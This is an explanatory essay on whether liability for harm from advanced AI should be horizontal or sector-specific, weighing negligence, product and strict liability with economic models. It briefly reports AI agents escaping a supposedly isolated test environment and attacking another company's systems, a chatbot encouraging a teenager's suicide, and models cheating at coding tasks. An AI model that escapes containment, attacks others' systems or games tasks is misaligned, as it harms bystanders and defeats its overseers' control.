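# Should liability for harms from advanced AI be horizontal or sector-specific?

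## What do horizontal and sector-specific liability mean?

Civil liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm to someone else. It can come from a contract or, where the two sides have none, from tort law, the general law of wrongs between private parties. Tort law already covers artificial intelligence (AI) much as it covers other technology, so a person whom an AI system injures can sue, and a court will decide the case under existing rules. Legislators have argued for most of a decade about whether AI needs its own rules and how widely each rule should apply. A horizontal liability rule applies to AI, or to all products, whatever the field of use. A sector-specific rule covers a single field, such as road vehicles, medical devices or companion chatbots.

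These terms come from the related debate on regulation. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, traces "horizontal" to the European Union's explanatory memorandum for its AI Act and "context-specific" to British policy papers. "Omnibus" means much the same as "horizontal", and "sectoral" much the same as "context-specific". Advocates of horizontal rules think that AI systems share certain causes of harm (opacity, complexity, unpredictable behaviour) and so need common treatment. Their opponents, including Park, think that harm from AI in medicine or lending mostly resembles the harm that already occurred in those fields.

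### What a claimant has to show

In a negligence case, the claimant must establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage, and AI complicates all four.

For physical injury and property damage, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only its customers, as an essay in the legal publication Lawfare explains. The duty is much narrower for financial and emotional harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions because its developer was careless and defrauds a consumer. Under existing American doctrine, the consumer has no negligence claim because the developer had no duty to guard against that sort of loss. German law protects interests such as life, property and personality but usually allows no compensation for purely financial loss, while French law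 recognises a general duty to avoid foreseeable harm, according to Montagnani, Najjar and Davola (2024), in *The EU Regulatory approach(es) to AI liability*.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Courts know roughly what a reasonable driver does, but they have far less guidance on what a reasonable developer of autonomous systems does. Montagnani and colleagues find that no accepted standard has yet emerged for such developers.

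Causation is the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wendehorst gives the example of a smart watering system that floods a house. The fault may lie in the system, in a humidity sensor the owner bought separately, or in another firm's weather data, and the owner may never find out which.

Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law recognises. Wendehorst argues that deleting a customer database from cloud storage should count just as smashing the hard disk would, but notes that lawyers still dispute this under national tort laws.

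### Negligence, defect and strict liability

The elements change with the standard of liability. Under a negligence standard, a person is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but a careful driver probably isn't if the cyclist swerves out of a hidden driveway.

Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person whose dynamite blasting hits a bystander with rubble and a person whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand. Some defences may still apply, such as an act of nature nobody could have resisted, but the claimant mainly has to prove causation and damage.

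Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defective product. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a California case about a soda bottle that exploded in someone's hand, Justice Roger Traynor argued that an injured person can hardly identify the cause of a defect because they do not know the manufacturing process as the maker does. The claimant therefore does not always have to show that the maker was careless, but does have to show that the product was defective, through a manufacturing fault, a bad design or a missing warning.

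This standard sits between the other two, but it can move close to fault. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, commends it for AI because it concentrates on the product and not on developers' often opaque practices. Yet many European countries allow a development-risk defence, under which a maker escapes liability if the science of the day could not have revealed the defect. Wendehorst observes that this brings product liability close to fault. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy organisation offers to American state legislatures, moves in the same direction. To decide whether an AI model is defective, a court would have to consider the developer's conduct, including how rigorously and independently it tested the model before release.

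### Scope, standard and liable party

The Future of Life Institute published a second model bill in the same month, July 2026. It also covers frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, but it imposes strict liability, and only for catastrophic harm. The institute says the bill's purpose is to give victims a remedy without requiring them to prove negligence or defect. The product liability bill covers developers, distributors and deployers, which are the firms or professionals that put an AI system to use. The strict liability bill makes developers liable and exempts deployers and end users, according to the institute's summary.

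A legislator has three choices, which people debating liability often conflate. The first is scope, the range of uses the rule covers. The second is the standard, which can be negligence, defect or strict liability. The third is the liable party, which may be the developer, the deployer, the user or some combination. Making one choice doesn't determine the others. Any scope can go with any standard, as the laws and proposals below show.

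| Scope | Negligence | Defect | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conduct or all products (horizontal) | French Civil Code, art. 1240 | EU Product Liability Directive (1985) | French Civil Code, art. 1242: things in one's keeping |
| All AI, or all frontier AI (horizontal) | Trump America AI Act, US discussion draft (2026) | AI LEAD Act, US Senate bill (2025) | Future of Life Institute model bill (2026): catastrophic harm |
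| One field (sector-specific) | US Federal Employers' Liability Act (1908): railway workers | German Medicines Act, s. 84 | German Road Traffic Act, s. 7: motor vehicles |

Some of the laws fit their cells better than others. French courts have narrowed article 1242, so it is only close to strict liability. German lawyers usually class section 84 of the Medicines Act as strict liability, but its main test is whether a drug's harmful effects exceed what medical knowledge regards as acceptable, which is in substance a defect test. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the Trump America AI Act draft would put a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, but also describes the draft as a move towards product liability.

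A rule can also be limited by kind of harm instead of by field. The strict liability model bill covers every use of a frontier model, but only for catastrophes. Wendehorst similarly separates risks to safety (death, injury, damage to property and data) from risks to fundamental rights (discrimination, manipulation), and concludes that they may call for different liability rules.

The question of which party should be liable deserves as much attention as the scope of liability, but gets less. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. The RISE Act, another 2025 Senate bill, would instead shield qualifying developers from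 claims over errors that arise when a "learned professional" such as a doctor uses an AI product at work, with exceptions for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, according to the text reproduced on congress.wiki. Where no statute assigns liability, it is unclear which party is liable. A model's behaviour depends on both its developer and its deployer, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents for dividing liability between them.

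### Liability after harm and regulation before it

A liability rule takes effect when somebody brings a claim after an injury, whereas regulation sets duties in advance that an agency can enforce even if nobody has been harmed. US Representative Lori Trahan has proposed drafts of both types. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes her June regulatory draft, which would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties for failure. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that her October draft, the CLAIM Act, would instead make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. A single bill can also combine liability and regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate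 draft that includes both a duty of care and a power to stop a release.

The two also meet in what Wendehorst calls non-compliance liability, where breaking a regulatory duty gives the victim a claim, so the liability can only be as good as the duty. The EU's data protection regulation and California's 2025 statute on companion chatbots both work this way.

### One model, four uses

Suppose a developer trains one general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks in many fields, and four uses of it lead to harm.

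A hospital uses the model to draft medication orders. The model writes a dose ten times too high, and a nurse gives it to a patient. The patient can sue the hospital and its staff under the ordinary negligence rules for medical care. Regulators may treat the software as a medical device. Law360's *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos* reports that several American states have passed AI laws that give healthcare firms new duties, even for tools they buy from others. A product liability claim against the developer is less certain because, as Ramakrishnan notes, no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

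Suppose a carmaker builds a developer's AI model into a car's driving system, and the car hits a pedestrian. In Germany, the car's keeper is strictly liable, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. The pedestrian may also have a product claim against the carmaker. The developer supplied only one component, so it may not learn of the accident until the carmaker or the insurer tries to recover from it what they paid.

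A start-up runs a companion chatbot on the model, and the chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide. Families have brought negligence and product liability claims over events like this. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss one such suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and the parties later agreed to settle. California's chatbot statute creates a separate claim for certain injuries. A teenager who suffers severe distress but no physical injury often cannot recover damages under ordinary negligence law.

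In the last case the developer runs the model as an agent, a system that carries out plans on its own, and it breaks into a stranger's computers. OpenAI reported a similar incident in July 2026, in which agents it was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites a follow-up investigation that found about 700 agents carried out the attack. The victim of such an attack need not be a patient, a road user or a customer, so the three sector regimes above do not cover it. Product liability probably does not apply either, since Ramakrishnan finds that it does not extend to models a developer uses internally without selling or distributing them. That leaves general negligence law, with its difficulties over proof of care and over whether lost data counts as damage. Graham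 (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the operators and developers of agents liable specifically for hacking incidents.

### The test for comparing the designs

The comparison here is about how much horizontal and sector-specific rules each lead the developer to spend on testing before deployment and on alignment, which is work to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend. A firm that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the damages they prevent, though the strength of that reason depends on the standard of liability.

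A liability rule's effect on the developer matters most because the developer controls the training data, the design and the evaluation results. A hospital can check a model's orders, but it can't retrain the model. Damages the hospital pays reach the developer only if the hospital can pass them back through prices, contracts or its own lawsuit. The Future of Life Institute asserts in the findings of its product liability bill that frontier developers usually disclaim liability in their contracts and leave it with their business customers. That is an advocate's claim, but if it is roughly right, a rule can compensate every patient and barely change how much the developer spends on testing.

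Legislators have other aims, and may reasonably rank them higher. One is compensation. The European Commission's stated purpose in taking up AI liability was to give victims of new technologies the same access to compensation as victims of older ones. A public fund could do this without lawsuits, and Wendehorst reports broad agreement that such funds are realistic for particular applications, such as connected driving, but not for AI in general. However, if every developer paid into the fund at a flat rate, being careful would not reduce what a developer paid. Another aim is legal certainty, which lets firms price their risks and buy insurance, and lets victims judge whether a claim is worth bringing. Broad immunity for developers would provide a lot of certainty, but it would remove most of their financial reason to test.

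## When does strict liability make a developer more careful than negligence?

Strict liability makes a developer pay for every harm its model causes, while negligence makes it pay only for harm caused by carelessness. In the standard economic model of accidents, both rules lead to exactly the same precautions, provided that courts make no mistakes and developers can pay what they owe. When one of these conditions fails, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, or less, and both conditions are doubtful for AI.

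The model separates a firm's care level, how much it spends on precautions each time it carries out an activity, from its activity level, how much of the activity it carries out. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced the distinction, and *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates it with numbers. In its example, an accident causes harm of 100, and the injurer, who could be a developer releasing an AI model, chooses between no care, moderate care and high care.

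| Care | Cost of care | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Injurer's cost under strict liability | Injurer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Society's total cost is the cost of care plus the expected harm, which comes to 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care is safer. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents expected harm of 5, while moving to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2. In general, the best level of care is the spending x that minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the remaining risk and h is the harm. That level depends on the size of the harm, so if the harm were 200, high care would be best, with a total cost of 22 compared with 23 for moderate care.

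Under strict liability, the developer pays for its care and for all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, if the court sets moderate care as the standard, a developer that meets it spends 3 and owes nothing. Taking less care would cost it 15, and taking more would cost 6 and bring it no benefit, so it again chooses moderate care. Shavell credits the economist John Brown with the first proof of this result, in 1973.

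The result depends on courts setting the right standard. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than its expected benefit. To apply the formula, a court must know what each precaution costs, how much it reduces the risk and what the defendant actually did. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only the size of the harm and who caused it.

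Users can often prevent accidents too, as when a hospital checks a model's medication orders. A user who expects full compensation has less reason to check. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which injured people cannot recover damages if they failed to take reasonable care. With that defence, both sides take the right amount of care in Shavell's model, but the court again has to judge whether someone took reasonable care.

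### How much of a risky activity goes ahead

Even when a developer would take the same care under either rule, strict liability can reduce harm by deterring some releases. Suppose that a release is worth 8 to the developer, and that moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 10% risk of an accident, with expected damages of 10. Under negligence, a developer that takes moderate care owes nothing if an accident follows, so it releases the model, gains 5, and leaves others to bear the risk. Under strict liability, the developer must also count the expected damages, which raises its cost to 13, so it holds the model back. This is the better outcome, because the total cost of the release exceeds its benefit.

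Shavell gives the example of an activity that a person can repeat. The first round is worth 40 to that person, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2. Each round costs 3 in care and 10 in expected harm, so two rounds are best. Under strict liability the person bears both costs and stops after two. Under negligence the person counts only the cost of care and does a third round. With no liability, the person takes no care and stops after four.

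A court could call the third round negligent. Courts rarely do so, because they would have to judge what the activity was worth and, for a firm, how much it should produce. One exception appears in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which says that driving down a narrow, icy mountain road can be negligent however carefully one drives, unless the route is very useful.

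A developer sets its level of activity when it decides whether to release a model and how many copies to run as agents. A claimant who argues in negligence that a carefully tested model should never have been sold is asking the court to weigh all the model's benefits against its risks. Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh them itself before release, because it will have to pay for the harm the model causes.

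The choice between strict liability and negligence matters more when more risk remains after reasonable care. Mowing a lawn carefully leaves little risk, so the choice makes little difference, but blasting remains dangerous even when done carefully. American law broadly follows this pattern. It reserves strict liability between strangers mainly for dangerous activities, and one of the tests in the *Restatement* is whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. A spelling checker is like mowing in that little risk remains after reasonable care, while an agent that can break into a stranger's computers despite its developer's precautions is closer to blasting.

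The model also assumes that the 8 is the whole benefit of the release. If a release would help many people who pay the developer nothing, strict liability could stop it even though it would be worth having.

### Developers that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it would owe. A firm with assets of 30 treats a liability of 100 as a liability of 30, because 30 is all it can lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this weakens the incentive to take care under both negligence and strict liability, but more under strict liability.

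In the example above, moderate care costs 3. Under strict liability, it cuts the firm's risk of losing everything from 15% to 10%, so the firm takes care only if 5% of its assets is more than 3, which means assets above 60. Under negligence, moderate care frees the firm from liability and so removes the whole 15% risk. It is then worth taking if 15% of the firm's assets is more than 3, which means assets above 20. A firm with assets of 40 therefore takes moderate care under negligence and none under strict liability. A firm with assets below 20 takes no care under either rule.

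Shavell assumes that care takes effort but does not use up money that a victim could claim. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the ranking reverses when firms pay for care in cash, with strict liability leading to more care. A ruined firm would have lost the cash it spent on precautions anyway, so those precautions effectively cost it less. The difference is small in the numerical example, where the threshold falls from 60 to 54 under strict liability and stays at 20 under negligence.

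A start-up that runs a chatbot on another company's model may own too little for either rule to give it much financial reason to test. One remedy is to make a richer firm liable as well. Shavell's example is a large construction company that hires a small plumbing firm and can supervise its work. The remedy is weaker if the richer firm can't observe or control what the poorer one does, and a model's developer will have more control over some start-ups that use its model than over others.

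Large developers can pay for a wrong dose or a car crash, so both rules still lead them to take equal care against accidents of that size. But if a catastrophe caused $1 trillion in harm and the example's proportions stayed the same, a developer would have to be worth $600 billion to take care under strict liability and $200 billion to take care under negligence. A developer worth $300 billion would then take care only under negligence, and one worth $100 billion would not take care under either rule.

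A rich firm's incentive to take precautions is weakest for those that help only in the worst accidents. Shavell describes a nuclear plant's owner who could add a concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell would limit the harm only in an accident that had already bankrupted the owner, so the owner gains little from building it. A developer in the same position might pay for tests that catch everyday errors and neglect work on rare disasters. It may also engage in too much risky activity. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a plant that could cause billions in losses, even though it would not build the plant if it had to pay for all of them.

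A regulator that knows which precautions are needed can require them whether or not the firm could pay damages later. A legislature could also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve firms' decisions but may keep out some firms with few assets. Shavell (1986) imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who would be willing to pay the $100,000.

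### Precautions that a court cannot see

So far we have assumed that the court knows exactly how careful the developer was. In practice, a court can check only some of a developer's precautions. Shavell gives the example of a driver. A court can often establish the driver's speed, but not how often the driver looked in the rear-view mirror. Negligence therefore gives the driver a legal reason to keep to the speed limit but not to use the mirror. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to do both, because each reduces the chance of causing an accident and having to pay for it.

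A negligence standard can cover a developer's documented tests before release, as it can a driver's speed, but research into why models misbehave is harder to cover, like how often a driver checks the mirror. Suppose a developer has taken moderate care and could spend 1 more on alignment research that would cut the risk of a harm of 100 from 10% to 7%. Under strict liability, the developer does the research because it saves 3 in expected damages. Under negligence, a developer that has already met the standard owes nothing, so the research only adds to its costs. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, lists research and development among the kinds of conduct that are hard to include in a negligence standard.

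A court that tried to include research in the negligence standard would have to decide whether, years earlier, a project had looked promising enough to justify its cost. The court might never learn that the research opportunity existed. Shavell points out in the 2002 work that including research can discourage a firm from starting it, because early results could be evidence that the firm should have gone further. A developer that runs an evaluation and finds a dangerous capability creates a record that a claimant can use. It can avoid creating that record by not running the evaluation, but a court might treat that failure as negligent in itself.

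Even under strict liability, a developer may do too little safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI companies underinvest in this research partly because much of the benefit spills over to their rivals. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the argument holds regardless. A strictly liable developer considers the damages its research saves it from paying, but ignores the accidents the same research would prevent at other firms.

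Uncertainty about the negligence standard can also make a developer too careful. Shavell shows this with slightly different numbers, in which high care costs 5 and leaves a 9% risk, so moderate care is still best for society. In his example, courts misjudge a firm's care by one level 33% of the time and by two levels 5% of the time. A firm that takes moderate care expects to pay 6.3 in all, because a court will wrongly find it negligent after a third of its accidents. With high care it expects to pay only 5.45, so it takes high care.

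The extra care goes into precautions that a court can verify. A doctor who worries that a court won't believe they listened carefully to a patient's heart may order an electrocardiogram, which leaves a record. Developers face at least as much uncertainty, since there is no accepted standard yet for makers of autonomous systems. An unclear negligence rule could therefore lead a solvent developer to do more documented testing, but less research, than strict liability would. This is a reason to doubt that strict liability is better for safety work in general.

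Court errors also remove much of negligence's advantage with poorer firms, because a firm that takes care may still be held liable. With Shavell's error rates and the original costs of care, the asset threshold under negligence rises from 20 to 50, compared with 60 under strict liability.

Product liability shares much of the weakness of negligence, even though American lawyers often call it strict. A claimant alleging a design defect generally has to show that the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, and Shavell classes this as a negligence rule. Claims about manufacturing defects, where one unit comes out worse than the rest, are the closest to strict liability. But copies of an AI model are normally identical, so most complaints will concern the model's design or warnings, and the developer will have little more reason to do invisible research than under ordinary negligence.

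Even under true strict liability, the claimant must prove causation, which the owner of the flooded house in Wendehorst's example might never be able to do. If only half of victims can prove who caused their harm, the developer expects to pay 50 per accident instead of 100. Moderate care then costs 3 but saves only 2.5 in damages, so the developer takes no care. Under strict liability, moderate care saves the developer money only if more than 60% of victims win full damages. Under negligence the threshold is 20%, although victims win less often because they have more to prove. Courts could make up the shortfall by raising damages in the cases that succeed. Shavell argues that dropping the causation requirement would be a poor solution, because a factory that had to pay for every cancer in its area, whatever the cause, might close even if it was worth keeping open.

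### Is product liability worth its cost?

Even without liability, developers often take some care, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set minimum standards. The discussion so far assumes they would take none. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond what the market and regulation already provide. They think it adds little for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because buyers and regulators quickly notice their problems, and they cite studies of several products that found no measurable gain in safety.

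They treat the other benefits of liability the same way. Liability can raise a product's price to reflect its danger, but this helps only if buyers misjudge that danger. Damages compensate the injured, but many injured people already have insurance. They weigh these benefits against the cost of litigation, which on average exceeds a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. They conclude that product liability is often not worth having for widely sold products, but accept that it may be for products that sell in small numbers.

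In the accident model, the market can make firms take care even without liability if buyers know the risk. Shavell gives another example in which a product costs 10 to make. Without care, each unit causes its buyer expected losses of 9, and care that costs 2 cuts those losses to 3. A careless firm can sell at 10, but the buyer's full cost, including expected losses, is 19. A careful firm sells at 12, which brings the full cost to 15, so buyers who know the risk choose the careful firm.

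This works only if buyers can tell one firm's risk from another's. Shavell used restaurants as an example in 1980. If diners know how common food poisoning is in general but not which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene has to charge more, but diners can't tell that it is safer, so no restaurant makes the effort. Business customers usually know more than consumers because they buy repeatedly and in quantity. A hospital group may be able to try several models before it signs a contract, while a teenager who downloads a companion chatbot has no comparable way to learn how it will behave after months of conversation.

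Shavell compares two products to show how such facts combine. Strict liability would give better incentives for microwave ovens if they gave off harmful radiation, buyers knew little about it and could do little to avoid it, and courts found it hard to tell whether a safer design was possible. Negligence is the better rule for commercial freezers, because buyers understand that a freezer may break down, and they control how well they maintain it and how much food they keep in it. Some AI products resemble the oven, others resemble the freezer, and many have some features of each.

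In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that Polinsky and Shavell rest a drastic conclusion on scant evidence. They say the studies of safety are inconclusive and much of the other evidence consists of anecdotes about products whose sales fell after injuries. They also find Polinsky and Shavell's confidence in markets and regulators inexplicable. They argue that few bodies of law could survive if each had to be justified by social science of this kind. They add that nothing in the argument is specific to strict liability, so if it succeeds, people injured by widely sold products should also lose their negligence claims.

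Goldberg and Zipursky mainly object that the cost-benefit analysis omits the basic principle that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account. That is a serious reason to keep product liability, but it has no bearing on how much a developer spends on testing. Their best point on that question is about evidence. A failure to measure an effect on safety does not establish that there is none, and the studies of cars and drugs come from industries with strong regulators. American developers of frontier models do not yet face similar federal regulation, and the duties that Trahan and others have proposed are still drafts. Even if one accepts all of Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, it therefore gives less support to removing liability for AI than for cars.

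Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that their argument does not support removing liability for harm to bystanders, who are neither customers nor users. Their examples are fishermen who lose their catch to an oil spill and homeowners hurt by an explosion at a chemical factory. These people cannot punish the firm by buying elsewhere, because they never bought anything from it. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car and a company whose computers an AI agent attacks are in the same position.

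A firm's customers also have little reason to act on a stranger's behalf. Suppose the expected loss of 3 in the pricing example falls on strangers instead of buyers. Under negligence, a careful firm still charges 12, and a customer who values the product at 13 buys it, although each unit costs society 15. Under strict liability, the price is 15 and that customer does not buy. Under negligence, a business paying for AI agents would likewise face a price that left out the risk to everyone else.

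Some customers may still leave a developer whose agents attack strangers, out of principle or because they fear being next. But Trout expects a serious AI accident to hurt the reputation of the whole industry, including firms that had been careful, and compares it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing such an accident has no commercial reason to count its competitors' losses.

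## Why does the scope of a rule affect spending on alignment?

A developer that sells one model to hospitals, carmakers and chatbot companies does much of its alignment work only once. Training the model to admit uncertainty, or to stop when an instruction looks dangerous, makes patients, pedestrians and teenage chatbot users safer. If the developer is liable in only one of those fields, it counts only the liability savings from that field when it decides how much of this work to pay for.

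Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a developer spends x on alignment and the expected harm from its model, across all fields, is 100/(1 + x). Early spending then prevents more harm than later spending. The developer is liable for a share k of the harm, so it picks the x that minimises its total cost, x + 100k/(1 + x). This is the care model again, with a liability share added. The cost is lowest where 1 + x = 10√k.

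| Share of harm the developer is liable for (k) | Spending on alignment (x) | Expected harm | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.36 | 5 | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A developer liable for a quarter of the harm stops spending on alignment at 4. Spending 1 more would reduce expected harm from 20 to 16.7, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only 0.8.

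The narrow rule also leaves the people it covers less safe than a wide rule would. If the harm falls equally on four fields, a rule that covers only medicine leaves patients with an expected harm of 5, while a rule that covers all four leaves them with 2.5. Patients benefit from the developer's liability to pedestrians because the same alignment work protects both.

On the other hand, most of the reduction in harm comes from the first quarter of coverage, which lowers it from 100 to 20. Covering the other three quarters only lowers it from 20 to 10. This assumes that harm falls gradually as developers spend more on alignment. If the gains came instead from one large project that cost 30 and cut expected harm from 100 to 20, the project would be well worth doing, but a developer liable for a quarter of the harm would save only 20 and would not start it.

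### Coverage matters more than the number of statutes

If four sector rules each make the developer liable for a different quarter of the harm, the developer is liable for all of the harm (k = 1) and spends 9, the same as under one general rule. Sector rules reduce safety when they leave some harm uncovered.

Sector rules probably cannot cover everything that general-purpose models do. In November 2025, a member of the ethics committee of the House of Commons of Canada asked Malo Bourgon whether Canada should build product liability into its AI framework. Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of superintelligent AI, replied that increasingly capable general-purpose systems "will be difficult to treat with liability in a sector-specific way". He explained that the same system that helps to discover drugs can also hack computers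 on its own or help someone to make a dangerous compound.

Bourgon said that he was speaking a little outside his field, and that liability would not remove the incentive to race towards superintelligence, which is his main concern. His examples still show how a sector-specific law would leave gaps, since a statute on medical software would cover a patient who took a drug that a model had designed badly, but not a company that the same model hacked. Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who testified alongside him, preferred adjusting existing laws, such as consumer protection acts and Quebec's civil code, to passing a separate AI act. Those laws are mostly general too, so the two witnesses disagreed more about whether AI needs a new statute than about scope.

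A horizontal rule doesn't guarantee full coverage either. If victims in every field recover only 36% of their losses on average, because they cannot prove causation or the law does not recognise the damage, the developer spends 5, the same as if it had to pay in full for 36% of the harm and nothing for the rest. A sector rule that makes claims easy to prove can therefore lead to as much spending on alignment as a general rule that leaves them hard to prove. General tort law also keeps k above zero in fields without their own statute.

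Another weakness of narrow rules is that a developer can reduce its liability by leaving the field they cover. If the rule covers only medicine, the developer could forbid medical uses in its terms of service, much as some suppliers of materials for medical implants stopped selling to implant makers. That might help or harm patients, depending on how good the model is, but it gives the developer no reason to improve the model for everyone else. Under a general rule, the developer would have to withdraw the model altogether to get the same reduction in liability.

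### How much alignment work carries over between fields

All this assumes that work done for one field helps the others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses, to compare two models given the same computing power and, for 95% of this training, the same data. For the other 5%, one model trained on health conversations and was rewarded for behaviour such as honesty and caution, while the other continued with ordinary data.

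The researchers then ran 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The health-trained model did better on 17 of them and significantly worse on one, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points. On a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible coding tasks, it scored 40% and the other model scored 14%. A model whose extra training left out health and science also improved on health evaluations. If these results hold more widely, a developer liable only for medical harm might also end up with a more honest coding assistant.

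These are test scores, though, and nobody knows how many accidents an extra 11 points would prevent. Safety can also vary a lot between subjects. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) examined open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that Google's Gemma 3 complied with 8% of test requests about trafficking but 93% of those about surveillance. These subjects are kinds of misuse, not industries, but a developer that looked only at the average of 44% would miss this variation.

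Medicine is the best example of alignment work specific to one field. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put dangerous but realistic medical questions to 15 models and concluded that neither general alignment nor medical skill guarantees medical safety. Further training on medical data sometimes made models less safe. One medical version of an open model gave unsafe answers far more often than the general model it was built from. Clinical validation, which means checking a system against real cases and clinicians' judgement, can catch such problems, but it is of no use to a carmaker.

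Suppose again that the harm falls equally on four fields, but that each field now needs its own safety work. A developer liable only in medicine spends 4 on medical work, and patients' expected harm falls from 25 to 5. Making the developer liable for car accidents as well would protect pedestrians but would not change what it does for patients, so widening the rule helps only the people it newly covers.

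A general rule of strict liability would also give the developer a reason to pay for clinical validation, because it would owe damages to injured patients. A sector rule has an advantage when the standard is negligence or defect, because a court then has to decide how much validation was reasonable, and a statute on medical software can specify that in a way that a statute on all AI cannot. A sector rule can also place the duty on the firm that adapts the model for hospitals, the firm most likely to notice if its own medical training has made the model less safe.

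Most developers work both on a model's general dispositions and on its errors in particular fields, and nobody has measured how they divide their effort. The wider the range of harm caused by general dispositions, such as deceiving users or cheating at tasks, the stronger the case for a horizontal rule. Errors caused by ignorance of a particular field are a weaker reason for one.

### Can liability on deployers reach the developer?

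So far k has meant the share of harm that the developer itself has to pay for. A deployer's liability can also lead the developer to spend more on alignment. A hospital that pays for every wrong dose will pay more for a model that makes fewer dosing errors, so a developer that wants the hospital's business has a reason to supply one.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, worked out when making only users liable is enough. They consider a product that can injure bystanders, such as a gun or a lawnmower, in a competitive market where buyers can see how safe each product is. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, user liability alone gives the best result. Because users bear the full cost, they take proper care, pay extra for the right safety features, and buy the right quantity. The manufacturer therefore makes a safe product even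 though bystanders can't sue it.

The argument fails if users are judgment-proof, because they have too little reason to pay extra for a safer product. Hay and Spier's remedy is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the user pays as much as it can and the manufacturer pays the rest. If a start-up with assets of 10 caused harm of 100 using a developer's model, the start-up would pay 10 and the developer 90. The start-up would still take too little care, but the developer would have the right incentive to make its model safe.

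Making a developer liable for damages that its customers cannot pay can backfire when some customers are more careful than others. The developer has to raise its price to cover those damages, and it may be unable to tell careful customers from reckless ones. If the careful ones are more sensitive to price, they leave first and the reckless ones stay. Hay and Spier show that making only the customers liable can then be better for society, even though some of them cannot pay.

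Bystanders face a further problem because they are not party to the contract between developer and deployer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a contract can divide losses between the two firms but does not allocate anything to the person harmed. If both firms expect that bystanders will never manage to sue, neither will pay for bystanders' safety. That expectation may be reasonable, since harm is difficult to trace to particular design choices, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

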